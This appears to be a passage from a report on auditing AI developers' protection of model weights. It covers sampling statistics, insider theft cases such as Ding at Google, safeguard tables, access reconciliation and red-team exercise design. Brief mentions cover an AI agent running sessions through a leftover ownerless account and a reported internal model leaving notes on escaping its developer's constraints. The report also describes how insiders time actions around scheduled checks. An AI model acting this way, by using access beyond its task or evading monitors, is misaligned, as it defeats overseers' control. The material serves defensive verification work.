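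HKICPA suggests testing every item for controls that operate about once a quarter, such as the approvals for the developer's four transfers of weights. For weekly or monthly controls it allows the examiner to pick specific items, but warns that the results cannot be projected to the rest. Linford & Co tests three months of a monthly control. If the organisation had skipped the control in one month out of twelve, that sample would have a 25% chance of including the missed month. The developer's examiner could read the records of all 52 access reviews in about 17 hours, at 20 minutes each, so there is little reason to test only some of them.

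Checking all four transfers establishes what happened in those four cases, but it is weak evidence of how reliable the process is. If the transfers are treated as a random sample of how the process behaves, four successes give an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, so a process that failed half the time could have produced them. To judge whether a fifth transfer would be done properly, the examiner has to rely on the design of the storage system and its requirement of two approvals before releasing a key.

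Some controls never operate during the period. minware's auditor marked several as "did not operate" because nothing had triggered them, and noted in its opinion that it had not tested the controls for one of the security criteria. An AI developer might have such a control, for example an emergency procedure for cutting off all access to weights. The examiner should report that the procedure was never used, not that it worked, and could ask the developer to run a drill.

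The examiner also needs evidence that the triggering event did not occur. In some cases, minware's auditor inspected a list of changes to confirm that there had been none. In another, which concerned confidentiality agreements, the auditor read the template and asked the chief executive whether anything had changed. An examiner checking whether the developer should have used its emergency procedure needs to search the year's security alerts, because the executives may not know about an alert that nobody followed up.

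### Controls that change during the year

Suppose the August shutdown lasted from the 11th to the 19th, and the developer then introduced new approval software on the new hardware. The year now contains two different controls and a gap between them. If sessions were spread evenly over the year, about 6,080 took place under the old software, 250 during the gap and 3,670 under the new software.

A random sample of 60 from the whole year would include only about 22 sessions under the new software. If all 22 were clean, the bound for the new control would be nearly 13%, compared with 4.9% for the whole year. Readers care most about the new control because it is still in use. If the examiner has to sample, it should take 60 sessions from each version and check all 250 sessions in the gap.

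HKICPA requires an organisation's description of its system to include relevant changes made during the period. It also advises examiners to report deviations in a control even if the organisation has since removed that control from the description. The examiner should therefore still report the August failures if the developer replaces the software that failed.

### Dividing the population by risk

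Examiners can also divide a population into groups, called strata, and test the riskier ones more heavily. This is useful when software can't match sessions to approvals, perhaps because some approvals are on paper. The developer's examiner might check all 250 sessions in the August gap and all 350 sessions by administrators, then draw a random sample of 200 from the remaining 9,400. If all 800 had approval, the examiner could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 140 sessions lacked it, all in the largest group.

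The plan works well if the examiner has guessed correctly where the failures are. The examiner will find all ten unapproved sessions if they are among the administrators' sessions, but has about a 19% chance of finding any if all ten are among the ordinary ones. A simple random sample of 800 from the full list would have had a 57% chance. A thief who knew how examiners chose their groups would use an ordinary account on an ordinary weekday. The examiner should therefore keep a substantial sample from the largest group and vary the other groups from year to year.

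Sample size should also reflect how well the examiner knows the organisation. GAO/CIGIE caution that deviations may be more frequent than auditors expect during the first two years of a new audit. Few AI developers have had an outsider test these controls, so a first examination should begin with larger samples than a client with a longer audit history would need.

### The weeks after the period ends

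ANS Group's auditor signed its report 74 days after the period ended, and minware's auditor signed after 62 days. Events in those weeks can affect the report in two ways.

Some discoveries change the conclusion about the period. If the developer learned in February that a thief had been using an approver's password since November, the approvals from that account in November and December would no longer count as evidence, and the examiner would have to retest them before signing. Other events, such as a change of approval software in February, don't change the conclusion, but the examiner should mention them in the report.

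Customers who want to cover the interval often ask for a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. No outsider tests that statement. The developer's examiner could provide better evidence by rerunning the matching program just before signing. After 74 days it would have about 2,000 new sessions to check, and the program would already exist. The next examination should cover the period from 1 January, so that every day of the new year also falls within a full examination.

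## Testing insider safeguards and access restrictions

A program that matches access sessions to approvals will not flag an engineer who obtains every approval and then steals the weights. An outsider has to break a rule to get in, which often leaves a mismatch in the records, but an insider already has permission and may never need to break one. Insiders also know which records their employer checks, and some run the checks themselves. At the invented developer, for example, the research operations manager runs the weekly access review, so she could keep an accomplice on the access list all year.

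### The Ding case at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of these chips to train large models. The charges concerned this know-how, not model weights.

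Google had many of the safeguards that a verifier would look for. It limited access to the trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them, logged file transfers and monitored some of the data leaving its network. It also compared the place where an employee's account logged in with the place where their badge opened a door. These safeguards failed in different ways:

- The access limits did not stop Ding because his job entitled him to the information.
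- The monitoring did not catch the uploads during the year in which he made them. Prosecutors said that his way of copying the files helped him avoid immediate detection.
- His contract barred conflicting outside work, but Google depended on him to disclose it. A Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. He told Google about neither.
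- Badge records put him in his office on three days in December 2023 when he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge for him.

Google did detect a further upload on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He kept his network access until about 29 December, when Google cut it off after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his older activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he had signed the statement.

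Google's logs had contained the evidence all along, so a verifier who tested only whether Google logged file transfers would have found nothing wrong. A more useful test is to take several alerts from the year and check how far back the investigators searched, whether they limited the person's access in the meantime, and what they accepted as proof of deletion. Early counts of what a thief took can also be too low. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500, about half the later figure.

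At the trial of a former Google engineer for stealing trade secrets, the defence argued that many of the documents were accessible to a wide range of the company's employees and contractors (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026). The jury rejected the defence's case. A verifier could settle that kind of dispute by counting the accounts that can open each document.

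In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities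 over trade secret theft*, 2026).

In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, the same judge called it "systematic" and "brazen", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If the first description is fair, the case is worrying, because a skilled insider would presumably have been harder to catch.

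### Failures that recur in older cases

Intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have dealt with insider threats for much longer than AI developers have. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw on past cases to warn organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem or that colleagues will act on warning signs.

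Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he spied for Moscow, and paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case files for signs that investigators suspected him. Jack Teixeira's superiors in the US Air National Guard twice warned him about his handling of intelligence, but he kept his access and continued to leak documents. In 2014 somebody drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor for months. Investigators have never publicly identified the culprit.

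In both the Teixeira and Ding cases, the employer had a warning and left the person's access in place. A verifier can test for this weakness by taking a few complaints or warnings from personnel files and checking whether they reached anyone with the power to suspend access. These cases all came to light, so they can't show how often insiders succeed.

### Eight safeguards and how to test them

The table sets out what each safeguard claims, the record it should leave, an outside test and the usual way it weakens over time.

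| Safeguard | Claim | Record | Outside test | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks found no reason to distrust the person on that date | Date, checks completed, decision and who made it | Compare the access list with completed checks; repeat a few, with consent | Lives change and rescreening falls behind |
| Least privilege | Each person can reach only what their current job requires | Permission lists with reasons | Compare permissions with a year of actual use | People gain permissions with each project and keep them |
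| Removal of access | Access ends within a fixed time when someone leaves or changes role | Departure and transfer dates; time of removal | Compare every pair of dates; look for later sessions | Departments stop telling each other about changes |
| Two-person approval | Nobody can open or copy weights alone | Requester, approver, time and files | Attempt access with one approval; study who approves whom | Approvers stop reading requests |
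| Emergency access | Staff skip approval only in an emergency, and someone reviews each use | Override, incident report and review | Match every override to an incident | Staff use it to save time |
| Limits on bulk transfer | No large copy can leave quickly or unnoticed | Traffic counts, settings and exceptions | Compare volumes with approved transfers; check who can raise the limit | Temporary exceptions stay in place |
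| Activity monitoring | Someone investigates unusual activity within a fixed time | Alerts, decisions and changes to the rules | Follow alerts to their conclusion; check that every system still sends its logs | False alarms wear analysts down; some systems stop sending logs |
| Separation of administrators from log keepers | Nobody who runs weight storage can alter its logs | Permission lists for both systems | Look for people on both lists | Reorganisations and holiday cover |

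Vetting offers the least assurance over time. Ding started uploading files three years after Google hired him, so even a perfect check in 2019 would have found nothing. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore calls for repeated checks. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and at the top two levels the company also interviews the person and their referees. From level 3 up, staff must report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. From level 4 up, they must also give notice of travel, and at level 5 some restrictions continue after they leave. Only level 5 staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present there.

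The interval between checks falls from 18 months at the lowest level to 13 months at the highest, both longer than the hypothetical developer's twelve-month period. If due dates were spread evenly, 80 of its 120 people would come due during the year at the 18-month interval, and about 111 at the 13-month interval. The examiner should calculate who was due before counting missing checks as deviations.

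Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that developers may need government help. Companies can't search intelligence files, and federal law bars most private employers in the United States from using lie detectors, though the Ames case suggests that this matters little. Rules that require employees to report foreign contacts or second jobs also depend on the employees' honesty. An examiner should ask whether the developer checks disclosures against outside sources, such as company registers. Google learned about Ding's company only after he had presented it at a conference.

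To test least privilege, the examiner looks for unused permissions. Suppose 38 of the 120 people with access opened no session all year. If each person has a 2% chance of being willing to leak, as Nevo assumes for illustration, revoking those 38 people's access would leave 82 and cut the chance that at least two are willing from about 69% to 49%. Some of the 38 may be on call for emergencies, but the developer could give them access when they need it.

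Two-person approval is much stronger if one of the two must come from a small group. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one level-5 custodian to take part in approving operations on weights. If six of the developer's 120 people were custodians, any pair of thieves would have to include one of them. On the same assumption, the chance that a willing pair exists drops to about 10%. However, an outside recruiter would know which six people to approach, so the developer should watch for pressure on the custodians as well as misconduct by them.

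The examiner should also count how often the same people approve each other. Two engineers who approved 600 of each other's sessions might have been the only two on the night shift, so a high count alone doesn't prove collusion. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion, and the examiner can check a year of approvals to see whether the developer did so. An AI system shouldn't count as either of the two people.

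Developers need emergency access because a second approver may be unavailable when something goes wrong. One sensible design lets one person cut off access to weights but requires two to grant it, so few emergencies require an override. The examiner should plot overrides by month. If they rose from, say, 3 in the first quarter to 19 in the last without a similar rise in incidents, staff had probably begun to use them for convenience.

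Limits on bulk transfer protect weights better than know-how. A cap low enough to make copying a 2-terabyte model take months would still have allowed every document Ding took. The developer needs separate controls on documents, such as alerts when someone opens many documents unrelated to their work.

The people who run weight storage should not be able to edit or delete its logs, but this separation can easily lapse. The examiner compares the two groups for every day of the year, because an engineer covering for a colleague during the August move could have held both roles for just nine days. The comparison should include anyone who can reset passwords for either group. Staff who could come under investigation should also not have access to the investigators' files, as the Hanssen case shows.

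### Comparing three lists

An access reconciliation compares who should have had access, who could have had it and who used it. For the hypothetical developer, the examiner needs the personnel records, the storage system's permission list and the log of 10,000 sessions. Each should come directly from the department that keeps it, so that no single team could alter all three to match.

The examiner starts with 31 December, when the permission list contains 133 accounts. Of these, 120 belong to the people on the approved access list, and 11 are second accounts for administrators on that list. The other two are not personal accounts. One runs backups and has a named owner, and the other has no named owner.

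The examiner then looks up the 120 people in the personnel records and finds 104. The other 16 are contractors, whose records are kept by the purchasing department, and 15 of them have current contracts. The examiner then rebuilds the permission list for all the other days from its history of changes, since someone might have gained access in May and lost it in June. Three mismatches need explaining.

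One contractor's account still worked on 31 December, although her contract had ended on 30 June. The log contains three sessions under her name in the first week of July. A colleague approved each one, and her former manager says she was finishing a handover. The examiner finds nothing to contradict this in the files she opened, the device she used or the traffic leaving the network. The more serious problem is that the purchasing department does not tell the research operations manager when it closes a contract, so the contractor stayed on the access list through 26 weekly reviews. The examiner then checks all nine contractors who left during the year and finds that four kept their access for more than a week.

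According to personnel records, an engineer moved from model training to a product team in March. Of the 41 sessions he opened after the move, 38 were in the first three weeks, as part of his handover, and three were in October. He says he opened the October sessions because he was curious about a new model. The approver assumed he was still on the training team. The weekly reviews had kept him on the access list because the review form included people's names and employment status but not their teams. All 52 reviews took place on time, but none could have caught a change of role. Of the 14 people who changed teams that year, five kept access they no longer needed.

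One account had no owner. Engineers created it on 11 August for the move to new hardware and meant to delete it afterwards. It was used for 90 sessions, 48 during the move and 42 later. An engineer had found that the account still worked and set an AI agent to use it for regular tests of new models. Reviewers never considered the account in their weekly review because they looked only at people. The examiner compares the 42 later sessions with the records of scheduled jobs and can trace 39 to the engineer who started them, but the other three match no job.

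The developer may never explain those three sessions. The examiner should check the traffic counts for a large transfer at those times, and report the sessions as unexplained even if it finds none. It should also ask whether activity monitoring raised an alert about any of the mismatches, since the monitoring is supposed to detect a former contractor opening weights.

The developer had claimed that only people with a current need were eligible for access. The reconciliation shows that this was false for at least nine people at some point in the year: four contractors who left and five engineers who changed teams. It was also false for the engineer whose agent used the ownerless account, if he was not on the approved list.

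 If he was on it, the figure is nine. The reconciliation can't establish whether any of them copied anything.

### Suppliers' staff and users of unrestricted models

The contractor went unnoticed because her record was in a different department. People who work for suppliers are harder to trace because their records belong to another company. The developer sent weights to outside data centres four times, so guards, technicians and cloud administrators there may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights. The examiner should ask each site for a dated list of these people and its escort records, and should find out who holds the decryption keys. If only the developer holds the keys, a technician who removes a disk cannot read it, but the weights may still be exposed while in use. Some cloud companies also give each customer a log of every time support staff open that customer's systems,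 which the examiner can match to support requests.

Thiergart and colleagues assign sensitivity levels to the staff of outside developers as well as to employees, and want contracts to pass security duties down to subcontractors. To test one of these duties, an examiner can choose a subcontractor's data-centre technician and ask for proof of the vetting that the contract requires.

Suppliers may not keep their records until the examination is finished. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include keeping access logs for computing facilities for 90 days, so the developer's contracts should require a site to keep its logs until the examiner has signed the report.

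Staff can also misuse internal models that lack the public versions' safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that researchers often work with such "helpful-only" models and warns that a malicious insider could use one to launch a cyberattack. None of the developer's six claims covers this risk, so the developer would need to add a seventh, for example that only people on approved projects can use such models and that it logs every request.

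To test that claim, the examiner compares the accounts that can reach each unrestricted model with the list of people on approved projects. An experienced reader then judges whether a random sample of requests fits each project's purpose. This safeguard tends to weaken when a project ends and its members keep their access, or when a new model inherits the old one's permission list.

The state laws do little to fill the gap. According to Transformer, the California and New York laws require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but set no minimum standard. Developers in California file their reports on this risk privately with a state office, where one adviser reviews them.

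### AI agents as holders of access

Ordinary access lists are designed for accounts that each belong to one person with a job, a manager and a leaving date, so they don't suit AI agents that work inside a developer, like those in the Hugging Face incident.

An agent often works under the login of the engineer who started it. The log then attributes the agent's sessions to the engineer, who may not have been working at the time. The first step is therefore to give agents their own credentials. Each agent's entry in the access inventory should then record the model and its version, the person responsible, the task, the permissions and an expiry time. If another agent started it, the entry should also identify that agent.

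Some of the eight safeguards need a different test for agents. An agent's access should end when its task does, so the examiner compares expiry times with job records instead of personnel records. The nearest equivalent to vetting is testing the model before it receives permissions, and that test is out of date once the model is updated. A weekly review is too slow for an agent that exists for an hour, but the examiner can check whether software refused permissions that the task didn't need.

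One agent should not approve another's request if both are built on the same model, because they are not independent in the way two people usually are. If one would break a rule, the other may well do so too. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

The examiner should also check what an agent can reach indirectly through other systems. An agent might not have permission to read model weights but be able to edit the code of a program that has that permission. Human engineers can have the same combination of permissions, but a developer may run far more agents than it has engineers and give them new tasks every day.

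### Privacy, labour law and whistleblowers

Closer monitoring means that more innocent people come under suspicion. Suppose 2% of the 120 people were willing to leak, and a monitoring system flagged 90% of that group and 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 14 people, of whom about 12 would be innocent. A flag therefore justifies checking the person's access records, but it is far too weak a basis for discipline.

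The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft supports using personnel records, because some insider crimes follow long-running disgruntlement or conflicts with colleagues. It also notes that this could raise significant privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers to be involved. The law varies by office location. European data protection law requires monitoring of staff to be necessary and proportionate, and German works councils have a say before an employer introduces it. In the United States, labour law protects employees who discuss pay and conditions or organise a union, so a developer can't use its security tools to spy on them.

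Security staff can reply that most of the useful evidence isn't private. The reconciliation above needed employment dates, teams, permissions and sessions, but not anyone's messages or medical history. The examiner can work with staff numbers and ask for names only where the records disagree. For vetting, the examiner can confirm that somebody completed each check and made a decision, without reading what the person being vetted disclosed. If local law prohibits the monitoring that a claim depends on at a particular office, the developer can deny that office access to the weights, and should state which offices the claim covers.

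Whistleblowers are a harder problem because an employee who gathers documents to show that the company has hidden a danger may look much like one who gathers them for a competitor. American trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. These protections are limited because a dangerous decision may not break any law, and an employee may not trust the company's own channel.

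Defenders of monitoring argue that a whistleblower with a safe channel does not need to copy anything, because they can tell an official which documents to demand. Critics answer that the company's logs may still show who opened those documents shortly before the complaint. Both arguments have merit, so the developer should restrict who may search the logs for the source of a complaint, and require approval for any such search from someone outside both the security department and the management team that the complaint concerns.

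An examiner can test whether the developer keeps to this. Suppose the security department investigated six of the 120 people during the year. The examiner compares their names with a list of people who raised safety concerns. It should get that list from whoever runs the reporting channel and not share it with the security department. If four of the six had recently raised a concern, the examiner needs to see what prompted each investigation and whether it began before the person raised the concern.

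## Staging attacks to test the defences

In a red-team exercise, an authorised team tries to steal the model's weights. This tests the whole defence at once, including the overnight analyst who has to decide whether an alert is serious. An examiner could find that all 10,000 access sessions had approval, that the access list was current and that every traffic limit was in place, and still not know whether a determined thief could get the weights out, because each of those tests covers only one control. A thief looks for gaps between controls and hopes that nobody notices in time.

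The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led mock attacks on power plants since 1991. NRC staff wrote in support of a 2026 reform that, even after several earlier inspections, the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's security plans. The European Central Bank similarly says in its rules for simulated attacks on banks, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), that ordinary penetration tests look for technical flaws, often in a single system, and don't show how an attack on the whole organisation would unfold.

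### Designing the exercise

The team needs an objective that proves a theft was possible without causing one. The ECB calls this a "flag". At the invented developer, it could be a harmless marked file, filled with random numbers and stored beside the real weights under the same encryption keys and approval rule. It should be as large as the weights, about 2 terabytes, because a small file could get past traffic limits that would catch a copy of the real weights. Defenders should not be able to tell it from a genuine model, so the examiner who tests the weight inventory has to know that one entry is a decoy.

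The developer's claim determines which attacker to imitate. If the developer claims that criminal groups could not steal the weights, the testing team needs roughly the skill, time and money of one. Under the ECB's rules, a separate threat-intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords. The bank then selects at least three scenarios that together cover theft of information, tampering and disruption. One scenario may use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack.

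A team that starts outside the company could spend the whole exercise trying to get in and never reach the weight storage. The ECB therefore allows "leg-ups", such as a login or a connection to the internal network, but advises against giving the team the flag itself or switching off a security control. A leg-up is also the practical way to imitate a recruited insider, because the ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing staff. The table shows how the developer could test different claims by changing where the team starts.

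| Attacker | What the developer provides | Claim under test | What should stop the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing | Any claim to withstand outside attackers | Defences at the network edge, then everything below |
| Recruited researcher | One eligible employee's login and laptop | No ordinary session offers a way to send weights out | Sessions without file download; blocked connections |
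| Recruited administrator | One storage administrator's account | No administrator can disable the controls alone | Second approval for any change |
| Two recruited employees | Two logins, one with power to approve | None of the six, which cover people acting alone | Traffic limits and activity monitoring |

The report on the exercise should list every advantage the testers were given, because a team that starts with an administrator's account and succeeds has not shown that an outsider could do the same.

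Secrecy matters because defenders who expect an attack will watch more closely than usual. Under the ECB's rules, only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The team includes people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, who can stop the defenders from calling the police about a simulated crime. An official from the supervising authority can refuse to recognise a test if the secret gets out. An AI developer should also keep the plan out of shared documents and chat, since AI agents that monitor its systems may be able to read them.

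Testing live systems can interrupt them or damage data. The control team needs authority to halt the exercise at any time, and should agree in advance on when to do so. For the invented developer, the conditions should include a threat to a training run, signs of a real intruder, and any step that would expose the real weights. If defenders catch the testers early, the control team can change the plan to keep the rest of the test useful, but the results should still include the early detection.

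The results should include whether the team reached the objective, how long the defenders took to detect the attack and how long they took to contain it. An alert should count as detection only if someone reads it. If the connection out of the storage network carries 100 megabits per second, copying a 2-terabyte file would take about 44 hours. If the defenders noticed after 20 hours and cut the team off 10 hours later, the team would have about two-thirds of the file. If containment took 30 hours because the right engineer was away for the weekend, the team would have all of it.

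After the exercise, the team has to remove any tools and hidden access it installed. The ECB warns that backups made during the test may still contain them, so restoring a backup months later could bring back the hidden access.

The developer then repairs the weaknesses, and the team tries again. It should repeat the route that worked and try close variations, because a hurried repair may block only the exact steps in the report. The ECB's procedure has a gap because the authority signs its attestation once it has approved the bank's repair plan, possibly before the bank has carried it out. A verifier of an AI developer should keep a weakness marked as open until the team's repeat attacks fail.

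### How banks and nuclear plants do it

Two industries have made simulated attacks a routine part of supervision. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). TIBER-EU describes how to carry one out.

| | Banks under DORA and TIBER-EU | US nuclear power plants |
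|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every three years | Every three years |
| Attackers | Outside specialists | Teams managed by the industry and overseen by NRC |
| Warning | Only the control team knows | The operator knows the date and receives the scenarios |
| Duration | At least 12 weeks of active testing | A week of planning on site, then a week for the exercises |
| Scoring | No pass or fail | Effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate |
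| Results | Authorities circulate common findings | Yearly totals, without details of weaknesses |

A bank's test can take more than a year. Preparation may last six months. After the attack ends, the reports, joint reviews and repair plan take about 18 weeks. In the reviews, attackers and defenders go through the events and discuss what the attackers could have done with more time.

Because TIBER-EU has no pass mark, banks have less reason to choose an easy test. But the attestation at the end confirms only that the test followed the rules. A bank whose attackers captured every flag could receive the same document as one that kept them out. To learn how well the defences worked, an outsider needs the summary report, which lists the flags the attackers captured and missed. The ECB calls the tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

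Britain has run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. Regulators publish common themes from recent tests every year so that the whole financial sector can learn from them, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counts 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. The figure suggests that even heavily supervised firms have many small weaknesses that an attacker could combine, but it doesn't show how many teams reached their objective, because a successful tactic is only one step in an attack.

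Mock attacks on nuclear sites give a more direct score. The NRC specifies the attacker that each plant must be able to defeat, and the mock attackers try to reach a set of safety equipment and simulate destroying it. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors oversaw 33 exercises in 2025 at power plants and one nuclear fuel site. They rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. A marginal rating means that the defenders stopped the attackers in time to save some of the equipment, but not all of it.

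The plants had considerable warning. NRC tells operators the date so that they can staff two guard forces, one for the exercise and one to keep protecting the plant. Operators also receive the attack scenarios, which they need to plan the simulation, and can challenge any they consider unrealistic. Two ineffective results under those conditions are more worrying than two in a surprise test would be.

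The NRC withholds details that could help an attacker, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Between 2018 and 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises and classed the resulting findings as having very low security significance. The public can't tell whether that judgement was sound.

In April 2026 the commissioners decided that NRC would stop running the exercises after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe one that each plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC staff list three safeguards against conflicts of interest in the current exercises: an independent attacking team, standard equipment and scenarios written by NRC. None of these applies when NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The staff argue that security has improved greatly over two decades, and the industry's trade association had asked for the change. In Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator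 phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, a safety advocate says the decision was a failure of the government's duty to protect the public.

For AI developers, the bank model suits attacks on computer systems, where surprise is possible and the attack may last weeks. The nuclear model's advance notice makes more sense for a staged break-in at a data centre, where a guard might injure a tester. Either way, someone other than the developer should approve the scenarios.

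### What AI developers have disclosed

The "red-teaming" results that AI developers publish usually come from attempts to make a model give dangerous answers. Less is public about simulated attacks on the companies' own defences. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it was working with SpecterOps, a security firm, on simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. The announcement did not include the attackers' starting positions, the number of attempts, the results or whether the model weights were a target. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 for outsiders who report serious security flaws. Such rewards help to find individual flaws, but they don't test whether the company's defenders would notice a theft.

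Anthropic's 2025 policy includes plans for independent red-teaming, but no results from it. METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI produced findings about safeguards against AI agents rather than human thieves.

A developer could disclose more without helping a thief. For each exercise, it could publish the date, the team's starting position, whether the team reached the marked file, how long detection took and whether a retest had confirmed the repairs. Anonymous totals like the NRC's would work less well for AI. With dozens of nuclear sites, a statement that two exercises went badly doesn't reveal which sites were involved, but if there are only six leading AI developers, people would soon learn through rumours which one had failed.

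### What failed attacks prove

If a team tries five times to take the marked file and fails every time, the formula for clean samples gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on how often that kind of attempt would succeed.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five failed attacks are therefore consistent with defences that an attacker would beat almost half the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 failed attacks. At 12 weeks each, run one after another, they would take more than 13 years.

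Even these bounds are too favourable, because they assume that the attempts are independent. Five attempts by one team with the same tools may all fail for the same reason, such as nobody on the team knowing about a flaw in the storage software. In the extreme case, all five must succeed or fail together, so they count as one attempt and the bound is 95%. Different teams with different methods and starting positions provide more independent evidence, but combining their results makes it less clear what "that kind of attempt" means.

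A real thief can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a red team that made five attempts would have a 59% chance of failing every time. A thief who made 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound applies only to attackers no better than the testing team. If skilled testers fail, less capable attackers who use similar methods will probably fail too, but a more capable attacker may know a route that the team never considered. Attackers can also put in far more work. Five testers working for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks, while the state-sponsored operation in RAND's fourth category, with 100 people for a year, puts in 5,200. The ECB adds that real attackers may prepare for months and don't face the legal and ethical limits that bind testers. An ordinary commercial exercise therefore can't support a developer's claim to withstand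 leading state groups. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to government penetration testing, which could narrow the gap.

An examiner learns more from one successful attack than from one failed attack. Suppose the examiner is unsure whether the defences are strong, so that 1% of attempts succeed, or weak, so that 20% do. A success is 20 times as likely if the defences are weak, while a failure is only about 1.24 times as likely if they are strong, so it would take about 14 failures to cancel out one success. The examiner can also interpret a success without assuming anything about how the testing team compares with real attackers, since the team has shown that the route exists.

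The developer may object that the team had help or got lucky. If the team had help, its success applies only to attackers who could have obtained the same access. If one person copied the weights by luck, that still disproves the developer's claim that no single person can copy them. The examiner should then check the history of the system's settings to find out when the weakness first appeared. A success in May might reveal a weakness that had existed since January, in which case the developer's claim had been false since then.

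### One announced test or several surprises

A developer that knows the date of a test can postpone risky changes, put its best analysts on duty and remind everyone about the approval rule. An announced test therefore measures how well the defences work when everyone is ready, and a pass is weak evidence of how well they work in an ordinary week. The test is still useful if the developer fails, since it would probably do worse without warning.

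A secret test can still miss a lapse because of its timing. If the invented developer held one 12-week exercise at a random time in the year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of overlapping with the nine days in August when the two-person rule was off. Even if they overlapped, the team might not try to copy anything on those days.

Smaller attempts can cover more of the year. For example, a tester could make a weekly request for a copy of the marked file with only one approval. An attempt every Tuesday would have caught a nine-day gap, but an insider who learned the schedule could switch the rule off on Wednesday and restore it by Monday. Choosing a random day each week removes that opportunity and would still have had at least an 87% chance of catching the August gap. These attempts test only one control, so they can't replace an exercise in which a team looks for its own route.

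Banks usually wait three years between full tests because of the cost. That is too long for an AI developer that replaces its hardware and trains new models within a year. A sensible programme for the invented developer would include one full secret exercise a year, weekly attempts to get around the approval rule, and a short exercise starting with an insider's access after any major change, such as the move to new hardware in August.

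If exercises are frequent, defenders may start to assume that every alarm is a drill. The developer should require them to treat each alarm as real until the control team tells them otherwise. The control team should tell them only after they have contained the attack, unless it has to stop the exercise for safety.

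## Gathering evidence between audits

Simulated attacks test a developer's defences for a few weeks, and an annual examination reviews events months after they happen. Between these checks, software can collect evidence every day and send it to a verifier without a visit. This could have alerted the invented developer's verifier to the August shutdown on the first day instead of the following winter. Brundage and colleagues expect continuous automated monitoring from AAL-3 upwards. Every kind of automatic evidence requires trust in some machine or person and misses certain events.

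### Automated configuration checks

A configuration check is a short program that compares a system's settings with approved values. For the two-person rule, it could read the number of approvals the storage system requires and raise an alarm if that number falls below two. If it ran every hour, it would produce 8,760 readings a year. The nine-day shutdown would have caused 216 failed readings in a row.

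These readings show the setting only at the moment of each check. If someone switched the rule off for ten minutes at a random time, an hourly check would have a one-in-six chance of catching it, and an insider who knew the schedule could avoid being caught. The storage system should therefore also report every change to the setting as it happens.

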